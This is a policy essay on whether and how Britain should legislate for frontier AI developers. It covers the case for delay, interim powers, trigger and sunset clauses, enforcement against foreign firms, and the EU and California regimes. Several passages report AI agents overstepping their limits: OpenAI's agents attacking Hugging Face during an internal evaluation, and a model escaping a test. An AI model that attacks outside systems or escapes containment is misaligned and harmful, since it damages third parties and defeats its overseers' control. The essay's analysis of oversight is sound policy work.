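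However, a data centre's owner would have little reason to care whether OpenAI must report incidents to a regulator. Narayan also told the MPs that none of the leading developers were in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". That overstates it a little, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But training mostly happens outside Britain already, so a law on training could drive little of it away.

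Investors also dislike uncertainty about the rules. In the debate on Westminster Brief, the Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, said that Labour's inconsistency about an AI bill was having a "chilling knock-on effect on investment and innovation". He did not want to copy the EU's law, so he was complaining about indecision more than asking for regulation. His complaint still weakens the case for waiting, because a government that keeps promising a law but doesn't produce one creates uncertainty for companies without providing the law's protection.

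Ministers connect growth with trust. Narayan told a parliamentary committee that the UK would gain from AI only if people adopted it with trust. At the July hearing, the business minister Blair McDougall said British companies' use of AI was widespread but often shallow, partly because people were unsure how far to go with it. A law might help, but it is hard to say how much, because few office workers know or care what developers must report to a regulator.

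If regulation deters investment now, it will also do so in 2030. Concern about investment is therefore relevant to how heavy the rules should be, but has little bearing on when to introduce them.

Some people would strengthen the existing regulators first. The Tony Blair Institute's paper said that a narrow bill on frontier AI could be justified only alongside more money for those regulators and a plan to fill the gaps in their powers. WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commons science committee endorsed regulation by sector in its last report before the 2024 election. Most people harmed by AI today are victims of a particular use, such as an unfair hiring tool, and existing regulators can help them soonest because they already have staff and legal powers. A new regulator would also compete with the existing ones for the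 same few specialists.

The government again relied on its existing regulators in its November 2026 reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had called the law "patchy and confused" and wanted immediate action. Ministers can improve the existing regulators and create a new one in the same Act, as the committee proposed. More money for the medicines regulator would not let it inspect an AI agent inside a developer's laboratory. Nobody has said how strong the existing regulators must be before Parliament can move on to frontier developers. The white paper that relied on them came out in March 2023, and by September 2026 MPs and peers were still finding gaps between them.

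### International principles first

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to wait because he thinks countries should agree on common principles before Britain passes further laws. Developers sell the same model in many countries, and if each country wanted a different report about the same incident, engineers would have to spend time writing each one. A British Act passed in the summer of 2027 might need rewriting after the G20 summit that November. The Tony Blair Institute's paper also warned that conflicting national rules could lead governments to compete for companies by asking less of them. Britain might also find it easier to broker a deal if it were not asking other countries to copy its law.

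But Burnham has already chosen the four principles he wants countries to agree. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain could require reports and outside checks now without contradicting anything it hopes to agree next year, and adjust the details later.

His timetable also fits poorly with his own warning. He told MPs that, on all the advice he had received, this was the period in which "the decisive decisions will need to be taken", according to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Business Quarter reports that he also accepted that safeguards might have to start before the summit, so he seems to see the order as a preference he could drop in an emergency.

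The plan also needs the support of both the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. If either refuses, ministers will have to choose between legislating alone and waiting longer, and Burnham has not said which he would do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee avoided this problem in its November report by treating an international convention as one of five approaches that should work together. The others were targeted laws, a duty to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, and criminal penalties for misusing models.

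### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

Narayan gave his fullest defence of the present system at the hearing on 8 July. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a law to get access to models before release. He added that Britain was the only other country that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at that stage, and that it had gained this access by hiring people the companies wanted to work with. He asked why anyone would replace a mechanism that was working, though he did not rule out a statute "at some point".

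Narayan also doubted that a law could achieve much. When Maynard said that Britain could not stop dangerous models from being released, Narayan agreed, and added that it could not stop Chinese ones either. He wanted the country to prepare for attacks and recover from them, because it could no longer hope to contain the technology completely.

This is a strong argument against replacing the Institute's relationships with legal notices, but a much weaker one against adding a legal power for use when those relationships fail. Narayan himself called Britain's access to the models "very tenuous", and September's interruption supported that description. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had already delayed access to some of them in the preceding weeks. Better defences are worth having in any case, but defenders need to know which threats to expect, and requiring developers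 to report incidents would help them.

By the Labour conference in late September, Narayan was saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese reports that Narayan also claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country did not have the energy or data centres to build one and its copyright law made it "illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual kind.

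The first reason may not stay true for long, partly because of his own efforts. In July he told MPs that he had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips to come to Britain. A chip of the H100 type performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. If a developer could use all 100,000 chips together, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for frontier developers, would take

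10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. The chips will probably go to several sites and customers, and nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need. But a shortage that the government is spending money to end is not a ban.

Lawyers doubted the second reason. John Buyers, a partner at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or is licensed to use. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue it, but it has probably not committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also ruled that Stable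 Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

Copyright would be a strange way to control dangerous AI even if Narayan were right about the law. It protects authors, who could sell licences to their work. A developer with enough money to buy them could then build whatever it liked, while a safer model trained on unlicensed books would still be unlawful.

### What has changed since 2024

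Much of the case for delay dates from 2024, when models could do much less. The Tony Blair Institute wrote in its paper that frontier systems posed "limited cyber-, bio- and national-security risks" that did not yet justify a restrictive approach. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but the tests and incidents of 2026 show that it no longer holds for hacking.

Narayan no longer describes the danger as small. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reports that when asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, he said the risks had grown. He was speaking in an interview with Ahmed (2026), *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, which followed warnings of an extinction-level event. Carrillo (2026), who attended the event for Imperial College's student newspaper, reports in *Minister sets out AI defence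 plans at Imperial event* that two weeks later Narayan called a breach of Britain's cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable". He also gave developers the sensible but non-binding advice not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

The public evidence about biological weapons has changed less, and people still disagree about extinction. Maynard quoted a government study of possible futures, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which said that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". Narayan replied that this was one of several scenarios and had a pretty low probability, but that he took it seriously because the harm would be so great.

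SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarises the Lords committee's complaint that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety. The committee thought fears about human extinction were exaggerated and that ministers should worry more about nearer dangers such as cyber-attacks. It was right about cyber-attacks, but they are now one of the best arguments for regulating frontier developers.

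American politics have changed as well. The Tony Blair Institute's contributors counted President Biden's executive order on AI among the binding rules that developers already faced. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They also gave the lack of American rules on models as a reason for Britain to hold off, but California now has a law on frontier developers. They suggested that Britain need not repeat safety tests that a friendly country had already done. Relying on those tests would save money, but it looks riskier now that the US government has asked companies to keep models from British testers.

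Two of the paper's premises still hold. Testing methods remain unsettled, and most frontier developers are foreign. But although the paper advised against rushing, it suggested early 2025 as an ideal time to introduce a bill, after the American election and before the EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose models. By December 2026 that date is nearly two years past, so the paper's advice is no longer a reason to wait.

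### How long a law takes

The Online Safety Act shows how slowly Britain can regulate a technology even when both main parties want to.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The government publishes its white paper |
| May 2021 | It publishes a draft bill |
| March 2022 | It introduces the bill in Parliament |
| October 2023 | The bill becomes law |
| December 2024 | Ofcom publishes its first codes of practice |
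| March 2025 | Platforms' duties on illegal content take effect |
| July 2025 | Their main duties to protect children take effect |

The first duties took effect almost six years after the white paper. The bill took nearly three years to reach Parliament and another 19 months to pass. Ofcom published its first codes about 14 months later, and the duties took effect three months after that. When the white paper came out, the best-known language model was GPT-2, whose text often became incoherent within a page.

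If ministers began with a white paper on frontier AI in spring 2027 and moved at the same pace, the first duties would take effect in early 2033. If they skipped the white paper and introduced a bill straight away, the duties would take effect in about spring 2030, after the next general election, which must take place by August 2029. A frontier AI law should be quicker, because it would cover a handful of developers instead of thousands of websites and would not start the same arguments about free speech. Still, the consultation that ministers promised "shortly" in January 2025 does not seem to have appeared. In the debate on Westminster Brief, Spencer said that the then technology secretary had suggested there would be no general AI law in this Parliament.

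Supporters of delay can reply that Parliament legislates quickly when it has to. The Coronavirus Act 2020 took six days to pass. On Saturday 12 April 2025, MPs and peers came back to pass a bill giving ministers control over British Steel's furnaces at Scunthorpe, and it became law that evening. If an AI system caused a disaster, Parliament could presumably legislate as quickly.

An emergency Act can grant powers, but it cannot provide trained inspectors or an agreed way of reading a developer's records. It may also be flawed. In July 2014 Parliament took four days to pass the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. A year later the High Court ruled part of it unlawful. An emergency Act could also come too late, because if a developer had already published a dangerous model's weights, the Act could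 not recover them.

Ministers could reduce these dangers by publishing a draft bill now, letting committees criticise it, and keeping it ready. This would cost very little and not commit the government to anything. But it would not help with incidents in the meantime, because a draft bill gives nobody the right to demand a report.

### Control and knowledge

The disagreement stems from the **Collingridge dilemma**, named after David Collingridge, the British academic who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell which changes it needs. By the time people understand the harm, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is expensive.

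In the Westminster Hall debate, an MP who had worked for Ofcom recalled that Britain had refrained from regulating the internet to support innovation. The MP argued that a few large companies had come to dominate it, and that it was neither as diverse nor as safe as people might have wanted. An early law could have prevented some of this, but one written in 1998 would probably have covered the wrong websites.

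Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, the risks of acting early and acting late are not equal, because a regulator can end a mistaken month-long delay to a model but cannot recall open weights that it wrongly allowed to be released. Patients or businesses may still lose something during the delay. But regulators can also be hard to reform or abolish. Their staff tend to defend the rules they know, and large companies that have paid to comply may want to keep the rules as a burden on smaller rivals. A cautious Parliament would therefore start with powers to obtain information, and make the restrictive powers easy to change or remove.

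### Interim powers for a minister

One way to act before a regulator exists is to give a minister some of its powers for a limited time. The Tony Blair Institute's paper suggested doing this with the power to impose penalties. The AI Security Institute would monitor developers and publicly report whether they had complied with their duties. It could not penalise them itself, but the minister could, based on its evidence.

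If the AI Security Institute found that a developer had concealed an incident, it would send its evidence to the minister and the company, and the company would have perhaps two weeks to answer. The minister would then impose a fine, order the company to correct the problem, or publish reasons for doing neither. The company could appeal to a tribunal. Once the permanent regulator opened, it would take over unfinished cases and the minister's powers would end.

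Britain did something similar in the financial crisis. In February 2008 Parliament took three days to pass an Act that let the Treasury take over failing banks, so that it could nationalise Northern Rock. The Treasury could make new orders under the Act for only one year. It used the Act again that autumn for Bradford & Bingley. Meanwhile officials worked on a permanent system, probably faster because of the deadline, and it became law nine days before the year ran out.

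A minister would be under more pressure over AI, because ministers also want developers to invest in Britain, and a developer's home government may object to a fine. A minister might also punish a developer whose owner had insulted the prime minister and go easy on a friendly one. The paper warned against this kind of politicisation. If the AI Security Institute had to publish its findings, MPs could at least see when a minister had ignored them.

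Interim powers can also last too long. A minister who enjoys having them has little reason to set up a regulator quickly, and the Treasury saves money by not funding one. The Act should therefore end the powers after a fixed period, such as two years, whether or not the regulator is ready. That might leave a gap in which nobody holds the powers, but the risk of one would push ministers to finish setting up the regulator.

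### A short Act with the details to follow

The paper also recommended leaving technical details out of the Act. Parliament would decide which sort of developer the law covers, what duties it has, the maximum fine, and the right of appeal. Ministers would set the thresholds, deadlines and reporting forms in secondary legislation, with advice from the AI Security Institute. When a threshold went out of date, ministers could replace it in months without a new Act.

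The contributors admired the bill that became the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and leaves ministers to work out what that means. It is a good standard because most people understand it. AI law has no equivalent, since nobody can say how safely a careful and competent human would help the public with virology. Leaving the details to ministers can also shift the delay to after a law is passed instead of removing it. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

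Parliament has little control over secondary legislation. Under the weaker procedure, the rules become law unless either House rejects them within about 40 days, and the government decides whether MPs get time to debate them. Under the stronger one, both Houses must vote in favour. Neither House can normally amend the text, so members who dislike one paragraph must accept it or reject everything. After rejecting a set of rules in 1979, the Commons did not reject another for more than 40 years. Ministers made England's first Covid lockdown rules on 26 March 2020, but MPs did not debate them until May.

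If an AI Act is vague, one minister could extend its rules from a few frontier developers to every software company, and a later one, under pressure from the industry, could raise the threshold until the law covered nobody. Critics call an Act that leaves nearly everything to ministers a **skeleton Act**, and peers have complained about such Acts for years.

Parliament can keep more control by putting limits in the Act. It could fix the list of duties and let ministers change only the numbers. It could also require the AI Security Institute to publish its advice before any change, so that MPs would know if a minister had rejected it. The most important changes can go through a slower procedure, in which ministers publish a draft, committees have about 60 days to comment, and ministers must consider the comments before the vote. AI can change a lot in two months, so the Act would also need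 a faster route for urgent changes. Changes made that way should lapse after a few weeks unless both Houses approve them.

### Duties that wait for a trigger

Parliament could also pass strict duties now but delay their effect until a specified condition is met. This appeals to people who think today's models do not justify licences but future ones might. Developers would know in advance the rules they would face, and nobody would have to write them in a crisis.

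The trigger might be a capability. For example, if Parliament had passed such a law in 2025, the law could have imposed stricter containment rules once a model completed a simulated attack on a company network by itself. Claude Mythos Preview would have triggered those rules in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That might have been just enough time for an inspection if inspectors were already in place.

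A capability trigger, like a capability threshold, fails if only the developer tests the model and does it badly, so the duty to provide access has to apply from the start. The people who choose the trigger may also choose the wrong ability. If the trigger were hacking ability, a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not set it off.

An incident is easier to recognise, but using one as the trigger means waiting until someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. It also gives developers a reason not to report near misses, because a report could bring stricter rules on them and all their competitors. Parliament could weaken that incentive by requiring several incidents across the industry before the duties apply, or by applying them at first only to companies that had tried to conceal an incident.

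Somebody would also have to decide whether the trigger had been met. An automatic trigger might impose heavy duties because of a faulty test, while ministers with discretion might always find a reason to wait. Britain already has a law of this kind, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make sweeping rules if a serious emergency has begun or is about to begin. The rules lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use it even in the pandemic, partly because other laws were easier to use. For AI, it might be better to let the AI Security Institute declare that a threshold had been crossed, with the duties taking effect a month later unless Parliament voted to stop them. The government could then no longer prevent the duties by doing nothing.

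### Expiry and review dates

An **expiry date**, often called a sunset clause, ends a law on a fixed day unless Parliament renews it. This suits rules based on weak evidence, because duties that prove useless lapse without a repeal bill, and ministers have to justify to Parliament any they want to keep.

An expiry date worked fairly well for the 2014 Act on communications records, which was due to lapse at the end of 2016. Parliament passed a fuller replacement a month before then, after much longer debate. It worked less well for the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, which Parliament passed about a week after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act's powers were supposed to last six months, but governments kept renewing and replacing it, and a version remained in force until 2001. Few MPs want to vote against a security law and then have an attack follow.

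Renewal votes can also be crude. Under the Coronavirus Act, the Commons voted every six months on the temporary powers but had to keep or reject them together. An MP who supported help for hospitals but opposed detaining infectious people could not vote for one and against the other. An AI Act should let MPs vote separately on incident reports, containment rules and limits on release.

An expiry date also gives companies a reason to wait. A developer might spend little on compliance in the final year and heavily on lobbying, and a regulator due to expire in two years would struggle to recruit. Parliament could avoid much of this by applying expiry dates only to thresholds and restrictions, which are the parts most likely to be wrong. The regulator and its rights to see models and be told about incidents could be permanent, with an independent review every two years. Those powers would also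 give MPs most of the evidence they needed when the restrictions came up for renewal.

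## Whether a UK regulator could bind American and Chinese companies

Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Parliament can apply a law to a company anywhere in the world, and has often done so. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore went too far when it called these firms "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Enforcing a law against a foreign company is harder, and depends on what the company has in Britain that it would rather not lose.

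### What companies have to lose in Britain

A regulator's main leverage over a foreign developer is usually the developer's access to British customers. If a developer ignored an order to stop selling a model, the regulator could ask a court to make app stores remove the product, payment companies stop processing subscriptions, and internet providers block the website. Ofcom can already seek such orders, which it calls **business disruption measures**, under the Online Safety Act. An individual could get round a block with a VPN, but a bank or a hospital would be unlikely to try. The company would lose most of its British income, though its customers would also lose access to the model.

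Many developers also have property and staff in the UK. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both have offices in London. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, explains that if a company with British assets refuses to pay a fine, Ofcom obtains a court judgment for the debt and bailiffs seize assets to cover it. An AI Act should make parent companies and subsidiaries liable for each other's fines, because otherwise a developer could avoid paying by keeping few assets in its British subsidiary. It could also make senior managers personally liable for ignoring a demand for information, as the Online Safety Act does. A company could avoid these penalties by closing its London office, but some of its researchers would probably join a rival instead of moving. Britain would also lose jobs and tax revenue.

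Very large fines can be counterproductive. Suppose a developer earns £40 billion a year worldwide, including £1.6 billion in Britain. A fine of 10% of its worldwide revenue would be £4 billion, or two and a half years of its British revenue. A company that expected such a fine might leave Britain before breaking the rule. If it left afterwards, it would still owe the fine, but bailiffs could seize only the assets it still had in Britain.

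Data centres in Britain cannot be moved abroad, and an inspector with a warrant can enter them. ControlAI proposes requiring their operators to track their hardware and check who their customers are. An operator that refused would lose its licence, and a developer that refused to identify itself would lose access to the computers. But the developer could rent computers in Ireland or Norway and serve British users from there with a barely noticeable delay. The rules would therefore cover only the training and hosting that companies choose to do in Britain, and making them strict would encourage companies to do less of it.

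The government is also a customer, and it does not need a new Act to refuse to buy a model that the AI Security Institute has not tested. A developer that refused testing would lose the contract and perhaps some private customers who follow the government's lead. Departments would have to use another model, possibly a worse one. UK public contracts are worth little to a company that sells worldwide, so the threat of losing them is probably more likely to secure small concessions, such as a minimum testing period, than to change how the company trains its models.

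Google DeepMind is the exception among the leading developers because its headquarters are in London. A regulator could inspect its offices, read its records and interview its researchers, although much of the computing takes place in Google's data centres abroad. If the company obstructed an inspector, British courts could punish both it and the managers responsible. If Google moved the laboratory, it would lose some of its best people and Britain would lose its most important AI company. The law should therefore not single out laboratories in Britain. That would burden DeepMind but not its American rivals, and give Google a reason to put its next research team in California.

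### Sales in Britain and training abroad

A UK regulator with the power to stop a model's sale in Britain still could not stop a company from training it in Texas. Its inspectors would have no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco, and an American court would be unlikely to help them.

Britain can still require evidence about what happens abroad as a condition of selling in its market. The medicines regulator inspects foreign factories that make drugs for British patients. It cannot force entry to a plant in India, but the owner lets inspectors in because the drugs could not otherwise be sold in Britain. An AI Act could require a developer to show how it trained and contained a model, or to admit an approved auditor, before selling the model in Britain. A developer that refused could not launch the model in Britain, but could keep it and sell it everywhere else.

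This bargain fails for a model that the developer never intends to sell. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. To influence such experiments, Britain would have to make the sale of OpenAI's other models depend on how the company behaves everywhere. Parliament could write such a rule, and bank supervisors already consider the whole of a foreign bank when they decide what its London branch may do. But withdrawing ChatGPT from millions of people because of an experiment in California would be extreme, and OpenAI would know that the regulator was unlikely to try it. A duty to report serious incidents wherever they happen is more realistic, because the regulator could impose an ordinary fine on a company that hid one.

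British rules might also spread without any enforcement abroad. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a paper from Oxford University, raises the hope of a "London Effect", in which companies follow British rules elsewhere too. The idea adapts the "Brussels effect" of EU law. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, are more sceptical, pointing out that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, America's direct influence over the industry and China's economic weight. Both views can be right, depending on the rule. If Britain requires a log of what AI agents do, a developer will probably keep the same log for every country, because two systems would cost more than one. But the developer will apply an expensive requirement, such as a month's delay, only to British customers.

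### Ofcom's fines and other evidence

The Online Safety Act is the best test so far of whether Britain can regulate technology companies abroad. Griffiths reports that by 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. According to an account quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs two weeks later that four of the nine sites that had not paid had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged.

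The American message board 4chan is among the companies that have not paid. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to provide information, and a further £520,000 in 2026. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in September because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, is immune from such suits. But the judge did not decide whether the fines were enforceable, and noted that American courts need not enforce foreign penalties. Preston Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, concludes that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, but he is probably right about companies that have no presence in Britain.

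These sites are a poor guide to how OpenAI would behave. Griffiths says that Ofcom began with small, risky services, most of them abroad, and expects larger firms to pay more often because they have more to lose in the UK. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. That figure weakens his own case, though the others may not have complied fully.

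An unpaid fine can also change behaviour. On 4 September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and announced that its site had introduced age checks, which were the purpose of the rule. The provider cannot have paid in full by October, because Ofcom had collected only £135,000 from all its fines by then.

Large firms tend to challenge Ofcom in court and then comply at least in part. X, Elon Musk's social network, now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on hate and terror content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first report showed that X was reviewing complaints faster, though Ofcom still had concerns about how well X removed illegal posts. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that a court rejected the three companies' claim that Ofcom's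 requests for data were too burdensome. Meta has separately challenged Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to set fines, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. An AI Act should define revenue clearly, because a developer facing a large fine would bring the same challenge.

Disputes about jurisdiction can take years, as a data protection case shows. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American firm that collects photographs of faces from the internet, about £7.5 million. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview sold its service only to foreign law enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British law did apply and sent the case back. By then the parties had spent more than three years disputing whether the Commissioner could act, long enough for AI companies to release several generations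 of models.

Merger control has worked better. In 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Meta to sell Giphy, an American library of animated images that had no revenue in Britain. Meta appealed, lost on the main points, and sold Giphy in 2023 for $53 million, a small fraction of what it had paid. Microsoft restructured its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard to win the authority's approval. In both cases the buyer had a large British business to protect and wanted secure legal title to what it had bought. AI developers also have large British businesses to protect, but they have no purchase that needs secure legal title.

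Griffiths suggests several improvements to the Online Safety Act that would also suit an AI Act. Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site just because it has not paid a fine. It also usually cannot seek an order against a site that has blocked British users but could readmit them at any time. Even an urgent interim order requires almost as much evidence as a final one. An AI regulator with these limits could spend months preparing a case about a model that its developer had already replaced.

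### Whether developers would leave

Companies often threaten to leave a market but seldom do so for long. In 2023 the head of WhatsApp said the service would rather be blocked in Britain than weaken its encryption. Parliament kept the power WhatsApp objected to when it passed the Online Safety Act, but ministers indicated they would not use it until doing so was technically feasible, and WhatsApp stayed.

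The closest example in AI comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a check on users' ages. Italy has a smaller economy than Britain, which suggests that a UK regulator could also get changes from a foreign company, though these changes cost OpenAI little. A company with little income in Britain may leave instead, as the image-sharing site Imgur did when it blocked British users in September 2025 while facing a data protection fine.

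A company can also withdraw only part of its service. In early 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to give it a way into encrypted files stored in Apple's cloud. Apple kept selling phones in Britain but withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers. An AI developer could similarly offer Britain an older model, or launch new ones here a few weeks late.

Britain would lose little if one of several similar developers left, since most customers could switch to a rival within weeks. The company would lose that business to the rival, which gives it a good reason to stay. The loss to Britain would be much more serious if the best model for finding security flaws became unavailable there while criminals abroad could still use it. A regulator should therefore be slower to block a model that British defenders depend on.

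### Open-weight models

Nearly all of these measures work only if the developer can switch something off, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights. A ban on sales has no effect because nobody needs to buy the model, and a fine is ineffective if the company has no income or property in Britain.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the model's weights, or use the model through American companies that hosted it.

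A Chinese developer may also be unable to cooperate. Since 2021, companies in China have needed official permission to give data stored there to a foreign law enforcement body, so a developer that answered a British regulator's questions might break Chinese law. Chinese ownership is less of an obstacle when the company has a large business in the UK. TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has a big London office and challenges British regulators in British courts, much as Meta does.

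A regulator could act against intermediaries instead. It could tell British cloud companies not to host a particular model, ask download sites to block it in the UK, and forbid banks or hospitals to build products on it. These steps would protect the public from careless use by law-abiding organisations, but would do little to stop a criminal who already had the model file and enough computing power to run it. The objection that Britain cannot enforce its rules is therefore largely correct for open-weight models.

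### What the EU and California can demand

Developers already have to satisfy two other authorities. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Office can evaluate models before release. These rules apply to American and Chinese developers that supply models in the EU.

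The AI Office began by requesting information from AI developers. Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) dates the first formal requests to 24 August and notes that developers of the riskiest models had to answer more questions. Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*) gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No recall or fine appears to have followed yet.

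The summer's incidents exposed a possible gap in the EU's AI Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays that the office questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the office has no authority over an unreleased model. Even a regulator overseeing a market of 450 million people may therefore be unable to control companies' internal experiments.

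The EU is also short of staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

California requires less but covers some internal use. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. An expert report then urged legislators to consider making developers publish their safety test results (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Under the law that followed, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours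 if it puts lives in immediate danger. The definition of an incident is narrow and might not cover an agent that hacked a company without injuring anyone.

| | EU | California | UK, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official access to models | Yes | No | If the company agrees |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes, narrowly defined | No duty specific to AI |
| Evidence about internal use | Disputed before release | Summaries of risk assessments | If the company agrees |
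| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | None |

A British Act could use much of the evidence that developers already prepare for the EU and California. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a developer gives the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards when it releases the model in the EU. Britain could require a copy on the same day. It could also accept incident reports written for the EU or California if developers added a few facts, such as whether the incident affected anyone in Britain. Britain should request these documents from the developer, because confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can pass on. Sending copies would be little extra work for developers, so the usual complaint about conflicting national rules would have little force.

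This would leave gaps, because a developer that launches in Britain before the EU may not have finished its European report, and a written report cannot replace testing a model with its filters off. Britain would also depend on rules that others could weaken. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Act should therefore list the information Britain needs and accept foreign documents that contain it, instead of copying whatever foreign law requires at the time.

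### American pressure

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or rules burdened American technology companies. It mentioned Britain's digital services tax and called for an inquiry into British and EU rules that affect free speech. That September the US and Britain signed a technology partnership, but the US suspended it in December. According to press reports, American grievances included Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food standards.

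Members of Congress want to remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in September. Tsai quotes Byrne's description of two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, either of which would do this and let Americans sue a foreign regulator in federal court over orders that they regard as censorship. An AI regulator that asked for incident reports would be a less obvious target than one that polices speech, but a developer might argue that compulsory safety statements restrict its speech too.

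There is some evidence that this pressure has affected British policy. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The Apple case offers clearer evidence. In August 2025 America's director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its order, but by October the Home Office had reportedly issued a new one that covered only British users. American pressure apparently led Britain to narrow its demand but not abandon it. Ministers have also kept the digital services tax and the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom has continued to fine American companies. An AI law that applied only to models on sale in Britain, and mostly required evidence that developers already produce, would probably survive similar pressure.

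### How much of the objection survives

The hardest case is a conflict between a British order and an American one. If Britain had required the Institute to test every frontier model before it went on sale in the UK, the White House's request in September would have forced Anthropic and OpenAI to choose between the two governments. They would almost certainly have followed the American request and delayed their British launches. British customers might have waited about three weeks, judging by the length of the real interruption and of the Institute's latest test. The delay would have been inconvenient, but it would have given the companies a commercial reason to press the White House for a quick answer. If the interruption had lasted a year, ministers would probably have had to choose between waiving the rule and leaving British companies with outdated tools.

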